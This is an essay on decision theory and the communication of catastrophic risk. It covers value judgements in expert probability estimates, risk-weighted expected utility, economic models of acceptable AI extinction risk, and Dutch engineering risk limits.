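The philosopher Gregor Betz recommends that advisers make their uncertainty explicit and retreat to weaker claims until they reach one they can assert with confidence. Henschen similarly suggests that if scientists accept a hypothesis at all, they should do so conditionally and explain what follows for people who face different harms and benefits. For example, a virologist who puts the chance of some research causing a pandemic at 1% could tell a legislature to ban the research if it thinks a pandemic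 would be more than 100 times as bad as losing the research.

Brown objects that each retreat gains certainty by giving up information, and that how far to retreat is another value judgement. "Between 0% and 50%" is a very safe estimate of the risk of extinction, but nearly useless. Rowe and Beard cite a 90% range for accidental nuclear war. A 99% range would have been wider, with a more alarming top end, and the evidence doesn't settle which one to report. But the legislature can at least see the "90%" and ask for the 99% range, whereas it can't see an adviser's private reasons for saying "likely".

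Blessenohl and Sarikaya suggest that the adviser instead choose whichever words will bring the listener's belief closest to her own. Suppose the minister hears "likely" as 80% and "about as likely as not" as 50%. An adviser whose belief is 64% should choose the second phrase, because it leaves the minister 14 points out instead of 16, and she can work this out without an opinion about sea walls. This solves part of the problem, but an adviser who can't narrow her belief beyond a range of 60% to 72% gets no clear answer, because she should say "about as likely as not" at 60% and "likely" at 72%. Blessenohl and Sarikaya also admit that the rule seems to require a lie whenever a lie would make the listener's beliefs more accurate.

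Coarse categories do more damage when the risk is catastrophic. The lowest category on the IPCC's scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0% to 1%. It would include both the median superforecaster's 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 and the upper limit of 2 in 100 million that once reassured physicists about the Brookhaven collider, although the AI estimate is about 190,000 times higher. If experts give numbers instead of words, Steele's problem is mostly reduced to rounding, but it is still serious near a risk threshold. If the limit is 0.5% and an expert is torn between 0.4% and 0.6%, she knows that her choice may decide the matter, so she should report both.

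### Priorities inside the models

Experts who report an exact probability from a computer model may not know which values went into it. Biddle and Winsberg made this argument about climate models in 2009, and Winsberg later developed it. Parker sets it out in four steps:

- Scientists calculate probabilities of future climate change from the spread of results across today's models.
- That spread depends on choices people made while building the models, such as which physical process to add next and how to simplify it.
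- The evidence often doesn't settle those choices, and social values fill the gap. Modellers worked hard on surface temperature and drought because people care about them, and nobody cares much about the average height at which air pressure falls to 200 millibars.
- Nobody can now correct for the effect of these choices. Many people made them over several decades, and each one affected what the next could be.

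Almost everyone agrees that values influence what evidence exists, and Jeffrey's defenders can accept this. Winsberg makes the stronger claim that values also affect the probability scientists assign given the evidence they have.

The first of Parker's two replies is that convenience can fill the gap just as well as values. A team might add a process because it already has the computer code, because its members are experts on that process, or because a leading group added it first. Henschen makes a similar distinction between value judgements and pragmatic considerations. Brown thinks pragmatic considerations are another kind of value judgement, but this seems too quick, because a modeller who reuses old code isn't expressing a view about whose safety matters. Still, if everyone's old code simulates monsoons badly, the people who depend on monsoons get worse forecasts, whatever the modellers'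 motives were.

The second reply is that precise probabilities were never justified, and rougher ones depend less on the history of the models. In 2007 the IPCC averaged the models' projections for each scenario and judged it "likely" that the real warming would fall between 40% below that average and 60% above it. For an average of 3°C, this gives 1.8°C to 4.8°C. If a different history of model-building had produced an average of 3.1°C, the range would have been about 1.9°C to 5.0°C, and few policies would change. Parker argues that Winsberg exaggerates the influence of values, but doesn't claim that rougher estimates remove it entirely.

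This reply is in some tension with Steele's argument, because wide categories make the choices inside a model matter less, but they make the choice between two neighbouring categories matter more. Dethier (2023) describes how the IPCC partly deals with doubts about its own probabilities by attaching a level of confidence to many of them.

The reply is also weaker for catastrophes than for average warming. Parker quotes the climate modeller Murphy and co-authors, who suggested when they published their projections in 2009 that users could rely on the distribution between its 10% and 90% points but not beyond them. A catastrophe is usually well beyond them, where a change to one equation can multiply the probability several times over. Parker worries more generally that experts publish estimates they wouldn't fully stand behind, because they are familiar with methods that produce exact numbers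 but not with methods for honest rough ones.

*Making Uncertainties Explicit* offers a sensible compromise, arguing that scientists can achieve Jeffrey's ideal of handing over value-free probabilities if their choice of methods adds little further uncertainty and nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate the result. A vaccine factory with thousands of test results could meet both conditions. According to the chapter, climate science doesn't. Estimates of human extinction are surely even further from meeting them.

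### The choices in a catastrophe estimate

The choices that go into an estimate of catastrophic risk differ a good deal in how much they depend on values and in whether an analyst can show a legislature how a different choice would have changed the result. Because of these differences, the influence of values doesn't mean that the public should distrust every estimate.

The definition depends most on values. Cairns, in *The WHO and the ‘Whose Values?’ Problem*, describes a dispute over the World Health Organization's (WHO) definition of a pandemic. In 2003 the WHO's guidelines described an influenza pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses". The WHO dropped those words in May 2009, as a new swine flu spread between continents, and declared a pandemic in June. Many governments had response plans that such a declaration was meant to trigger. The virus turned out to be mild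 for most people, and the Council of Europe accused the WHO of changing the definition to fit the virus. The WHO replied that it had only changed a description.

In April 2009, the same virologist with the same evidence should have given very different probabilities of a swine flu pandemic under the two wordings. Neither wording was more scientifically correct. Choosing between them meant choosing between the risk of a late response to a deadly virus and the risk of an expensive response to a mild one. Definitions are also the easiest choice to show to the person receiving the estimate. An analyst can give one probability for a pandemic that kills a million people and another for one that kills a billion, and the legislature can use whichever it cares about.

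Choosing the experts is less clearly a value judgement, although a ministry that would rather prepare too much than too little might invite the more worried ones. An organiser can report each group's answers separately, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its AI experts and superforecasters, but this leaves out the views of any group the organiser didn't think to ask.

An analyst's starting belief, or prior, affects the resulting probability estimate. Suppose a type of laboratory has operated for a combined 100 years without a serious escape. Ann starts out treating every possible yearly probability of an escape as equally plausible. The standard formula then puts her estimate at 1 in 102, or about 1%. Bob has studied similar laboratories and starts out expecting about one escape in 1,000 years, as confident as if he had already seen about that many years of data. His estimate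 after the same 100 safe years is 1 in 1,100, or about 0.09%. After 100,000 safe years their estimates would be almost identical, but decisions about the laboratories have to be made long before then.

Ann and Bob may have the same values. Majszak (2025) argues that climate scientists deal with some kinds of uncertainty through intuition and knowledge they can't fully put into words, and that this is as subjective as a value judgement without being one. This seems true of many priors. But if Ann chose hers because she thinks missing a danger is worse than a false alarm, she has put her risk appetite into the estimate. Jeffrey noted in 1956 that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to make probability a matter of logic, eventually called the choice between rules for learning from evidence a practical decision. Either way, an analyst can recalculate with another prior in minutes and show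 both results.

Unmodelled causes are much harder to show. A model of laboratory accidents may leave out sabotage, or a kind of accident nobody has thought of. Leaving a cause out amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which the analyst hardly ever believes. She can publish one figure from the model alone and another with an allowance for what it misses, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg recommend for flawed arguments. But the allowance is a guess, and she can't list alternatives for causes that nobody has imagined.

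Small decisions made early in the work pose a harder problem. Someone once had to record, for example, whether a technician with influenza had caught it in the laboratory or at home. According to Brown, Henschen thinks the risks of error in such decisions add up to the total uncertainty of the final result, so nobody needs to consider them separately. Brown answers that even if the probabilities add up in this way, the consequences don't, because an early mistake can harm different people from a mistake at the end. A wrong entry about the technician could lead to a safe laboratory being closed long before anyone uses the entry to estimate the risk of a pandemic. Brown concludes that scientists can leave a few of their value-laden decisions to the recipient, but not all.

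Even the choices that an analyst can show soon produce too many estimates for a minister to read. Three definitions, two groups of experts, three priors and two treatments of unmodelled causes make 36 estimates, so somebody has to pick which ones go on the first page.

### From value judgements to public deliberation

Even if experts can't remove every value judgement from an estimate, it doesn't follow that citizens should make those judgements instead. Surgeons make value judgements throughout an operation, such as how much healthy tissue to remove for safety, and few patients would want an assembly to make them instead.

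Blessenohl and Sarikaya give a good explanation of what is wrong with leaving the judgements to experts, which any case for involving the public needs. When a campaigner persuades a minister that a policy is wrong, the campaigner's values influence the decision only because the minister found the argument convincing and could have ignored it. But if a scientist reports that a pollutant is toxic partly because she favours regulation, her values influence the decision without the minister ever considering them. The minister can't avoid this by ignoring scientists, since that would be reckless. Blessenohl and Sarikaya call this kind of influence procedurally unjust, even when the scientist's values are good.

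This argument strongly supports limiting experts' discretion, but it gives weaker support to any particular way of doing so. It can also support Jeffrey's ideal as something to aim for, since an expert who can't eliminate the effect of her values can still try to reduce it, as a judge tries to be impartial without fully succeeding.

Cairns proposes that the public should control only some of the judgements, and compares science to the law. A legislature defines slander, and a jury decides whether the evidence shows that the defendant committed it. The jurors have to judge how much doubt is acceptable, which involves values, but nobody thinks they should consult an opinion poll first. Their verdict is legitimate partly because elected legislators wrote the definition. Similarly, if a democratic process had defined "pandemic", the WHO's experts could perhaps decide for themselves whether the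 evidence showed that one had begun. This would take much less time than opening every scientific judgement to the public, and make it harder to change a definition during an emergency.

The jury analogy is helpful, but it supports experts less than Cairns suggests. Jurors are ordinary citizens, chosen largely at random, who hear evidence and deliberate, so they resemble a citizens' assembly more than a scientific committee. In criminal trials, the law also sets how sure they must be before they convict. A legislature could set a similar standard for catastrophic risk by saying in advance, for example, whether it wants a best guess or a figure that the true risk is unlikely to exceed. Experts would then have much less need to choose between caution and accuracy themselves, but this would not help resolve disagreements over the probability itself, like the one about gain-of-function research.

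### Whose values, and how to use them

The simplest remedy is for experts to disclose their value judgements. Rudner thought that scientists would become more objective by being precise about the value judgements they make, and Douglas has suggested that advisers explain theirs. Blessenohl and Sarikaya doubt that this helps a minister much. If an expert says that her 2% estimate reflects a cautious attitude, the minister still doesn't know whether her best guess would have been 1.5% or 0.2%, and isn't qualified to work it out. Her disclosure is more useful as a reason to seek a second opinion than as a way to correct her estimate.

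Where possible, it is better for experts to publish several estimates under different assumptions, because they then do the recalculation themselves. This works well for definitions and priors. For choices hidden in a model, the closest equivalent is to have separate teams build their own models, though teams that trained together and share code may make the same choices without noticing.

When experts can't avoid a value judgement, they could base it on somebody else's values. Andrew Schroeder proposes that scientists use the informed values of the public and its representatives, and prefer the more common ones if they can't accommodate everybody. Schroeder thinks existing data is often good enough to identify those values. Cairns objects that experts who follow the majority at their own discretion may neglect minorities, who then lose the support of scientific evidence in political arguments.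 Data on the public's values is also scarce for catastrophic risk. An expert would need to know how many false alarms people would accept to avoid missing one real catastrophe, and hardly anyone has thought about that. Surveys may not help much, because the public's estimates of extinction risk changed greatly when the Forecasting Research Institute changed the question format.

Zeynep Pamuk proposes that citizens take part in the assessment itself. In Pamuk's "science courts", experts who disagree argue for different ways of settling a question that the science leaves open, and a representative jury of citizens questions them, deliberates and says which it prefers. This deals with unexamined values more directly than the other remedies, because opposing experts have a reason to expose each other's assumptions. But Cairns points out that using this process for every value judgement would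 be very demanding for scientists, and that fair rules within the court don't remove inequalities outside it. If the WHO's member states acted as the jury, for instance, poorer countries might hesitate to contradict the governments that lend them money.

A court of this kind would be worth the trouble only for a few large disputes, and it shouldn't vote on the probability. Citizens have no special insight into how often laboratories leak, and a majority for 0.1% would be no evidence that the risk is 0.1%. They are better placed to choose the definition, say how cautious the headline figure should be, and ask for calculations the experts hadn't planned. A jury that heard Lipsitch and Fouchier argue about influenza research could find out which old accident records the two men interpret differently and ask each for an estimate that leaves those records out, even though it probably couldn't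 tell which of them was right.

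## How risk appetite changes the decision when the probability stays the same

Suppose experts agree on what counts as a catastrophe, keep their own caution out of the estimate, and tell a legislature that a proposed technology has a 5% chance of causing one. The legislators may all believe this figure and still disagree about whether to allow the technology, even if nobody has made a mistake.

The disagreement is easier to follow if each outcome has a number for how good it is. Here, doing nothing is worth 0, a technology that works is worth 10, and a catastrophe is worth −100. These numbers are illustrative, and many people would put a catastrophe far lower.

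### Three rules for the same gamble

A legislator who maximizes expected utility calculates 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. This is more than 0, so she votes to proceed. She would do so as long as the chance of catastrophe, p, stayed below 1 in 11 (about 9.1%), the point at which 10 × (1 − p) = 100 × p.

A rule called risk-weighted expected utility leaves room for more caution. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, explains it by first rearranging the ordinary sum. Begin with the worst outcome, since you can't do worse than that, and then add each possible improvement, weighted by your chance of getting it. In the example this is −100 + 0.95 × 110, which again comes to 4.5. Buchak then lets people weight each improvement by a function of the chance, called r, instead of by the chance itself. The function runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls in between. With two outcomes,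 the rule is:

value = worse outcome + r(chance of the better outcome) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Someone who cares most about bad outcomes will give less weight to gains she might not get. She could, for instance, square the probability of avoiding catastrophe. Since 0.95² is 0.9025, she values the gamble at −100 + 0.9025 × 110 = −0.725 and votes against it. She would accept a probability of catastrophe, p, only up to about 4.7%, where (1 − p)² = 100/110. A colleague more willing to take risks might use the square root instead and accept anything up to 17.4%.

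The same method works for more than two outcomes. In Buchak's example, a man can take a dull job worth 4 or join a start-up that could be worth 1, 4, 6 or 7. The start-up is certain to be worth at least 1, and has an 80% chance of being worth at least 4, a 30% chance of at least 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 1 plus each further increase multiplied by its chance, which comes to 4.01, slightly more than the dull job. If he squares the chances, the start-up is worth 3.10, and he should take the dull job.

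A third legislator ignores the benefits and applies a fixed risk threshold of one in a million. The technology's risk is 50,000 times that threshold, so she would reject it even if success were worth 10,000 instead of 10. To get her threshold from expected utility, you would have to value the catastrophe at about −10 million; with Buchak's rule, you would have to raise the chance of success to a power of about 95,000, where the cautious legislator used 2.

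| Rule | Value of proceeding at 5% | Highest acceptable chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 4.5 | 9.1% |
| Risk-weighted, chance squared | −0.725 | 4.7% |
| Risk-weighted, square root of chance | 7.2 | 17.4% |
| Fixed threshold | not needed | 0.0001% |

The legislator who squares the chance of avoiding catastrophe still believes that the probability of catastrophe is 5%. She gives catastrophe a weight of 9.75% in her decision, but that weight isn't a forecast, and she has no reason to ask the experts for a higher estimate. Squaring roughly doubles the weight of any small risk, so a risk of one in a million counts as about two in a million. This caution is fairly mild and changes the decision only when the gamble was already close.

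Her refusal also depends on inaction being perfectly safe. If inaction carried a 0.4% chance of the same catastrophe, she would value it at about −0.8, slightly worse than the gamble, and would vote to proceed.

A legislator might vote against the technology for other reasons. She may think more prosperity would add little to lives that are already comfortable. If she values success at 5 instead of 10, the expected utility is 0.95 × 5 − 5 = −0.25, so she refuses even if she doesn't dislike risk itself. Or she may doubt that anybody knows the chance is 5%. People call all of these attitudes a low risk appetite, but a legislature would need a different way to find out about each one.

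### When extra wealth is worth less and less

Economists have mostly studied the declining value of gains. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how large a chance of human extinction a society should accept in return for the growth advanced AI might bring. The answer depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If the curvature is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If it is 2, the dollar is worth a quarter as much, and if it is 3, an eighth.

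In Jones's simpler model, AI makes people 10% richer every year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and society chooses how long to run it. With a curvature of 1, society should run it for 40 years, which makes people about 55 times richer and has a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. With a curvature of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. Jones acknowledges that the 1% is made up. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never switch the AI on, even with a curvature of 1.

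A second model, from *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), treats the danger as a single gamble at the start, in which an AI takes over the economy and either serves people well or kills them at once. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that society should accept in each model.

| Model and benefit if all goes well | Curvature 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
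| Jones: 10% growth | 35% | – | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Jones: unlimited wealth at once | 93% | – | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Jones: 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | – | 29% | 26.5% |
| Growiec and Prettner: 30% growth | 45% | 0.28% | 0.00115% | – |

(Jones's first column uses 1.01. Growiec and Prettner's row discounts the future at 3% a year.)

Even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk when curvature is above 1, because well-being then has a ceiling. Jones assumes that Americans value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. With a curvature of 2, this puts present well-being at 6 and the ceiling at 7. If people would otherwise stay at 6 forever, they should accept at most a 1 in 7 (14%) risk to reach the ceiling. But ordinary growth would eventually take them most of the way there, and in Jones's model this halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%. With a curvature of 1 or less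 there is no ceiling, so any chance of survival would justify a gamble on infinite wealth, which Jones finds unappealing.

The ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives, so halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk considerably. In a simple case with no discounting, Jones calculates that a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to double everyone's life span. This result depends on treating a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones points out that many people think extinction is worse and would set stricter limits.

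With a curvature of 2, Jones's society accepts a 4.9% risk, while Growiec and Prettner's accepts 0.00115%, about 4,000 times less, even though it is offered faster growth. Curvature therefore can't explain the difference, most of which seems to come from different assumptions about how well off people already are. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence, and their results imply that they set today's level at about 47,000 times subsistence. With a curvature of 2, this puts present well-being at 99.998% of its upper limit, compared with 86% in Jones's model, so people have almost nothing to gain. If people today consumed 50 times subsistence instead, the same formula would allow a risk of about 1.1%.

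This is a good reason not to quote either figure as the risk a rational society should accept. The models are more useful for finding out which assumptions matter. A legislature given only the final percentage could easily mistake an economist's choice of units for a finding about human extinction.

The curvature is also uncertain. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because it fits studies of how individuals behave, but those studies cover decisions such as saving and working, and they warn that it isn't obvious how people's wish for a steady income relates to their prudence about extinction. For example, knowing that someone keeps six months' wages in the bank doesn't tell us what chance of human extinction she would accept for a cure for cancer.

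### Aversion to risk itself

Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin as strong evidence that curved utility doesn't explain all reasonable caution. If it did, nobody would need Buchak's rule. Suppose that, however rich or poor you were, you would turn down a coin toss that could lose you $100 or win you $110. Many people would. Rabin showed that if you turn it down only because your utility is curved, you must also turn down a coin toss that could lose you $1,000 or win you any sum at all, which is absurd.

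In another puzzle, from the economist Maurice Allais, someone will draw a ticket numbered from 1 to 100. In the first choice, you can take $1 million whatever the number, or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and $1 million on the rest. In the second, you can take $1 million on tickets 1 to 11 or $5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and either option pays nothing on the other tickets. Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that most people take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second.

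Nobody who maximises expected utility can choose that way. Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option you pick, so they shouldn't affect the decision, and tickets 1 to 11 are identical across the two choices. Buchak's rule allows the pattern. Suppose $1 million is worth 1, $5 million is worth 2, and the person squares the chance of getting at least each amount. The sure million is then worth 1 and the gamble 0.99, while in the other choice the safer option is worth 0.012 and the riskier one 0.02. This person takes the sure million but the riskier option in the other choice, because a one-point drop in the chance of winning matters more to them from 100% than from 11%.

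Critics answer that people with such preferences can end up paying for nothing. If the person just described holds the first gamble, she will pay a dollar to exchange it for the sure million. Somebody then draws a ticket and tells her only whether the number is 11 or lower. If it is, she can keep her million or go back to the gamble, which now has a 10-in-11 chance of paying $5 million. By her own rule the gamble is now worth 1.65, more than the million, so she pays another dollar to go back and is two dollars worse off than if she had never traded. If the number is 12 or higher, she keeps the million, which the gamble would have paid anyway, and is one dollar worse off.

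Buchak argues that neither this nor any other argument shows expected utility to be the only rational rule. One reply is that a person who sees the second trade coming can refuse the first, or commit in advance to keeping the million. That is reasonable for an individual but harder for a legislature, which can't easily bind its successors. One government might pay to shelve a dangerous technology, and the next might pay to revive it after a partly reassuring test, even if both had the same values and attitude to risk.

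A different objection is that the new rule is unnecessary. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, shows that expected utility can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. One way is to count the risk as part of the outcome. Perhaps success is worth only 4.5 instead of 10 if it required gambling with everyone's lives. Expected utility then gives 0.95 × 4.5 − 5 = −0.725, the same result as squaring the chance of success.

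Buchak argues at length against this kind of translation. One worry is that if people may write any feature of a gamble into its outcomes, expected utility no longer rules anything out, so it can't advise anybody. Buchak's version also has a practical advantage for a public body, because it puts the attitude to risk in one place, where people can inspect it and argue about it. An analyst who instead lowers the value of success from 10 to 4.5 may leave readers thinking that the technology itself is less useful. Buchak also proved that if a person's preferences obey certain conditions, they determine a single function r, so in principle we could work out somebody's attitude to risk from their choices. The proof doesn't settle whether anyone may then apply that attitude to other people.

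Expected utility has its own difficulty with tiny probabilities of enormous value, which *Expected Value Fanaticism* discusses. Suppose the technology in our example would normally achieve nothing, but had a one-in-a-billion chance of creating a future worth a trillion. That chance adds 1,000 to its expected utility, which easily outweighs the 5% chance of catastrophe. Someone who squares the chances would value the gamble at about −9.75 and refuse it. But squaring only postpones the problem, because she would accept if a promoter promised a future a billion times better.

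Philosophers have not settled this dispute. Bottomley and Williamson (2023) argue in *Rational risk-aversion* that expected utility forbids too many reasonable preferences, but that Buchak's theory also has faults. Easwaran (2026) has since extended Buchak's theory in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*. A legislature can still calculate the decision under both rules. If the rules agree, as they would at a probability of 2% or 20% in our example, the legislature doesn't need to resolve the dispute. Between about 4.7% and 9.1% the rules disagree, so the members would have to say how much they dislike the gamble.

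### When nobody is sure of the 5%

So far the legislators have all trusted the estimate. If you had watched one coin land heads in about half of 1,000 tosses and knew nothing about another, you might put the chance of heads at 50% for both. Most people would still rather bet on the coin they had watched. A strict follower of expected utility can't have that preference, because the two bets have the same probabilities and prizes.

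Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate Change Assessments*, want public decisions to take risk appetite into account. They build on Hill's earlier work, whose main idea is that the higher the stakes, the more confidence we should require in a probability before acting on it. You might board a bus without a ticket on a rough guess that no inspector will come, but you would want much better evidence before approving a nuclear plant near a town, even if your best guess about the chance of trouble were the same.

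Their method uses nested probability ranges. Suppose experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, with medium confidence that the true figure is between 3% and 7% and high confidence only that it is between 1% and 15%. They can be more confident in the wider range because it is a weaker claim. The decision-maker first decides how much confidence the stakes require, then takes the matching range and applies a rule for choosing within it. One rule is to judge each option by its lowest expected utility in that range.

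For a minor matter, the legislature could use the best estimate, which gives an expected value of 4.5. With the medium range, the lowest expected value, at the 7% end, is 0.93 × 10 − 7 = 2.3, so it would still proceed. With the high-confidence range, the lowest is −6.5, at the 15% end, so it would refuse. The experts' best estimate stays at 5% in all three cases, and nobody's valuation of the outcomes changes.

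Judging everything by its worst case is extreme, and some theorists prefer a weighted average of the worst and best cases. The best case here is the 1% end of the high-confidence range, where the gamble is worth 8.9. A legislator who gives equal weight to this and the worst case of −6.5 gets 1.2 and votes to proceed. Only a legislator who gives the worst case more than about 58% of the weight would refuse. So even after agreeing on a range, people still need to decide how pessimistic to be.

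The philosopher John Broome, whom Bradley and colleagues quote, rejects this approach. On climate policy, he advises people to "stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded", and do the best they can with the probabilities. His objection has some merit, because wide ranges make nearly any unfamiliar activity look unacceptable in the worst case, and the danger from forbidding it may be just as poorly known. If a ban on influenza research might leave the world helpless in a natural pandemic, a cautious legislature needs a range for that risk too. But Broome's advice means picking one number from the range, and that choice can determine the decision, as it could with accidental nuclear war.

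One advantage of the proposal is that scientists state how confident they are in each range, while the public or its representatives decide how much confidence a decision of this importance requires. Bradley and colleagues therefore suggest that scientists report the same risk at more than one level of confidence, and that policymakers tell them at the outset which levels would be useful. Otherwise scientists choose the level themselves, and in this example their choice could decide the vote.

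*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a reply to the proposal, argues, however, that the IPCC's scientists couldn't do their part. They would have to start with a set of probability distributions, each based on all the evidence, and then sort them by plausibility. No such set exists for most features of the climate. Even for the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, one of the best-studied quantities in the field, researchers published one of the first serious attempts to combine all the evidence only in 2020. Nobody has a principled way to decide which distributions belong in the inner range and which in the outer.

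This is a serious objection to using the method mechanically, and it is stronger for human extinction, where the evidence is much weaker. A rougher version might still work if a legislature said in advance whether it would act on the experts' best guess or on a figure the true risk is unlikely to exceed. Experts would interpret "unlikely" differently, but the legislature would at least choose for itself how cautious to be.

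### How engineers write risk appetite into rules

Regulators set risk limits so that engineers don't have to debate decision theory for every new chemical plant. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of a Dutch engineering textbook, describes two kinds of limit, one of which caps the risk to any one person. In the Netherlands, a new plant may not expose someone living nearby to more than a one-in-a-million chance of death each year. According to the textbook, people accept a risk of about 1 in 100 a year when they climb mountains, but much less when someone else imposes the risk and they don't benefit from it.

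A limit on individual risk takes no account of how many people would die together. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant and someone who faces a one-in-a-million yearly chance of human extinction run the same personal risk. So regulators add a limit on large accidents:

yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people ≤ C / N^α

C sets how strict the limit is for a single death, and the power α expresses the attitude to large disasters. If α is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer, and engineers call the limit risk-neutral. If α is 2, it has to be a hundred times rarer. The Dutch use a C of 1 in 1,000 and a power of 2 for industrial plants:

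| Accidents that kill at least | Limit with power 1 | Limit with power 2 (Dutch rule) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| 100 people | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 10 million years |
| 1,000 people | 1 in a million years | 1 in a billion years |

The usual justification for the higher power is that the public reacts more strongly to a thousand deaths in one explosion than to a thousand separate deaths on the roads. The regulator therefore counts each death in a large accident as worse than a death in a small one, whereas the cautious legislator dislikes uncertainty about the outcome. Someone could hold the regulator's view and still follow expected utility, by assigning accidents a disutility that rises faster than the number of deaths.

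Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that limit lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions, and that regulators should minimise the expected disutility of accidents instead. We can construct an example using the Dutch rule, whose limit for 100 deaths is once in 10 million years. A plant fails if its only possible accident would kill 100 people and happen twice in 10 million years. Another plant could have accidents that kill 1, 10 or 100 people, and stays 10% below the limit at each of those sizes. It passes, although it would cause about 50 times as many deaths on average. Even if we square the number of deaths in each accident, to reflect a strong aversion to large ones, the plant that passes is about a third worse than the one that fails.

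In their defence, the lines are simple to check, and regulators can publish them before anyone applies to build. The Dutch also don't treat theirs as final. Officials have to justify allowing a plant that exceeds the line, and explain why the risk is acceptable even when a plant doesn't exceed it.

Nobody designed these limits for human extinction, and extending them that far gives strange results. For 8 billion deaths, the limit is about 1 in 8 trillion a year with a power of 1 and less than 2 in 10²³ with a power of 2. The physicist Adrian Kent's proposed limit for collider experiments, 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, lies between the two. No safety case could demonstrate a risk as low as the Dutch formula requires, because the chance of a mistake in the argument would be far greater. A legislature that adopted the formula for catastrophic risk would in practice ban anything for which somebody could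 describe a credible route to disaster.

Thresholds raise a further problem when people use them to ignore smaller risks. Smith, a philosopher at Edinburgh, observes that people commonly ignore small risks in everyday decisions, but under expected utility theory even a small probability counts. Small risks add up. If a government approved 100,000 independent projects, each with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, every project would meet the threshold, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5%. Dutch engineers can address this by setting a limit for the whole country and dividing it among the installations. For a thousand plants, their formula gives a C of 1 in 1,000.

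## Whose risk appetite should count

Somebody chose the strict power of 2 in the Dutch formula for industrial accidents, and that choice applies to everyone who lives near a Dutch chemical plant. People who share a danger can't each have the level of risk they would prefer, as mountaineers can when they pick their climbs. Everyone alive shares a catastrophic risk, so any limit on it will be too strict for some people and too lax for others.

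### Choosing for somebody else

Philosophers have mostly studied a simpler case, in which one person chooses for another. Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, surveys their answers using a medical example. One treatment is certain to shorten a patient's life by two years. Another has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it at all. The second treatment takes fewer years on average (1.8), but a sensible patient might choose either. A relative deciding for the patient could follow her own attitude to risk, the patient's, or some fixed level of caution that is right for all such choices.

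Each answer has defenders. The philosopher Luc Bovens thinks the relative is allowed to be more cautious than the patient would be, because the relative will feel responsible if things go badly. Others think that ignoring the patient's attitude would be paternalistic. Experiments on how people choose for others have also had mixed results. Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021) quotes a review by Pavel Atanasov of 28 results from 18 studies, in which people chose slightly more cautiously for others than for themselves. The difference was 0.15 standard deviations overall and 0.33 where losses were possible, with no significant difference where people could only gain. Another review, which Thoma cites, found shifts towards caution in some settings and towards risk in others.

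Thoma argues that the answer depends on what a risk attitude is. Suppose the relative picks the gamble for a patient who would have refused it, and the patient is lucky and loses nothing. The relative has still imposed something bad on her if she dislikes danger in itself, but not if she was cautious only as a way of trying to live longer, because then she got everything she wanted. Thoma compares the second case to a shopper who always takes the left-hand one of two identical lettuces but isn't wronged if someone hands her the other.

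The relative may also have a stronger duty to defer than a government does. The relative makes a choice that would normally belong to the patient, whereas no citizen had a personal right to decide whether a laboratory may alter influenza viruses. A government might still have a reason to reflect its citizens' attitudes, since many people think the state should be neutral between different ideas of how to live. But that reason doesn't settle what the government should do when those attitudes conflict.

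### Buchak's case for caution

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues for caution whenever we choose for someone else and don't know what risks they would accept. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure the pain of a spasm but make a pulled muscle agonising. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle a little. You might reasonably try heat on yourself, but Buchak thinks you should give your acquaintance ice, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

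Buchak's general rule for choosing on someone else's behalf is to follow that person's risk attitude if you know it, and otherwise to choose as the most cautious reasonable person would. "Reasonable" excludes, for example, someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident. Learning that most people would take the risk isn't enough to change the decision if a sizeable minority wouldn't, whereas it makes sense to go by what most people like when buying someone an ice cream. Buchak's explanation is that you owe people a justification when another choice would have turned out better for them, and a stronger one if they end up badly off.

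In that paper, Buchak uses the rule to argue about how benefits should be shared, concluding that society should give extra weight to the interests of its worse-off members. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports that Buchak's later work on climate change applied the rule to decisions that mainly affect future people and concluded that we should make "a very risk avoidant choice".

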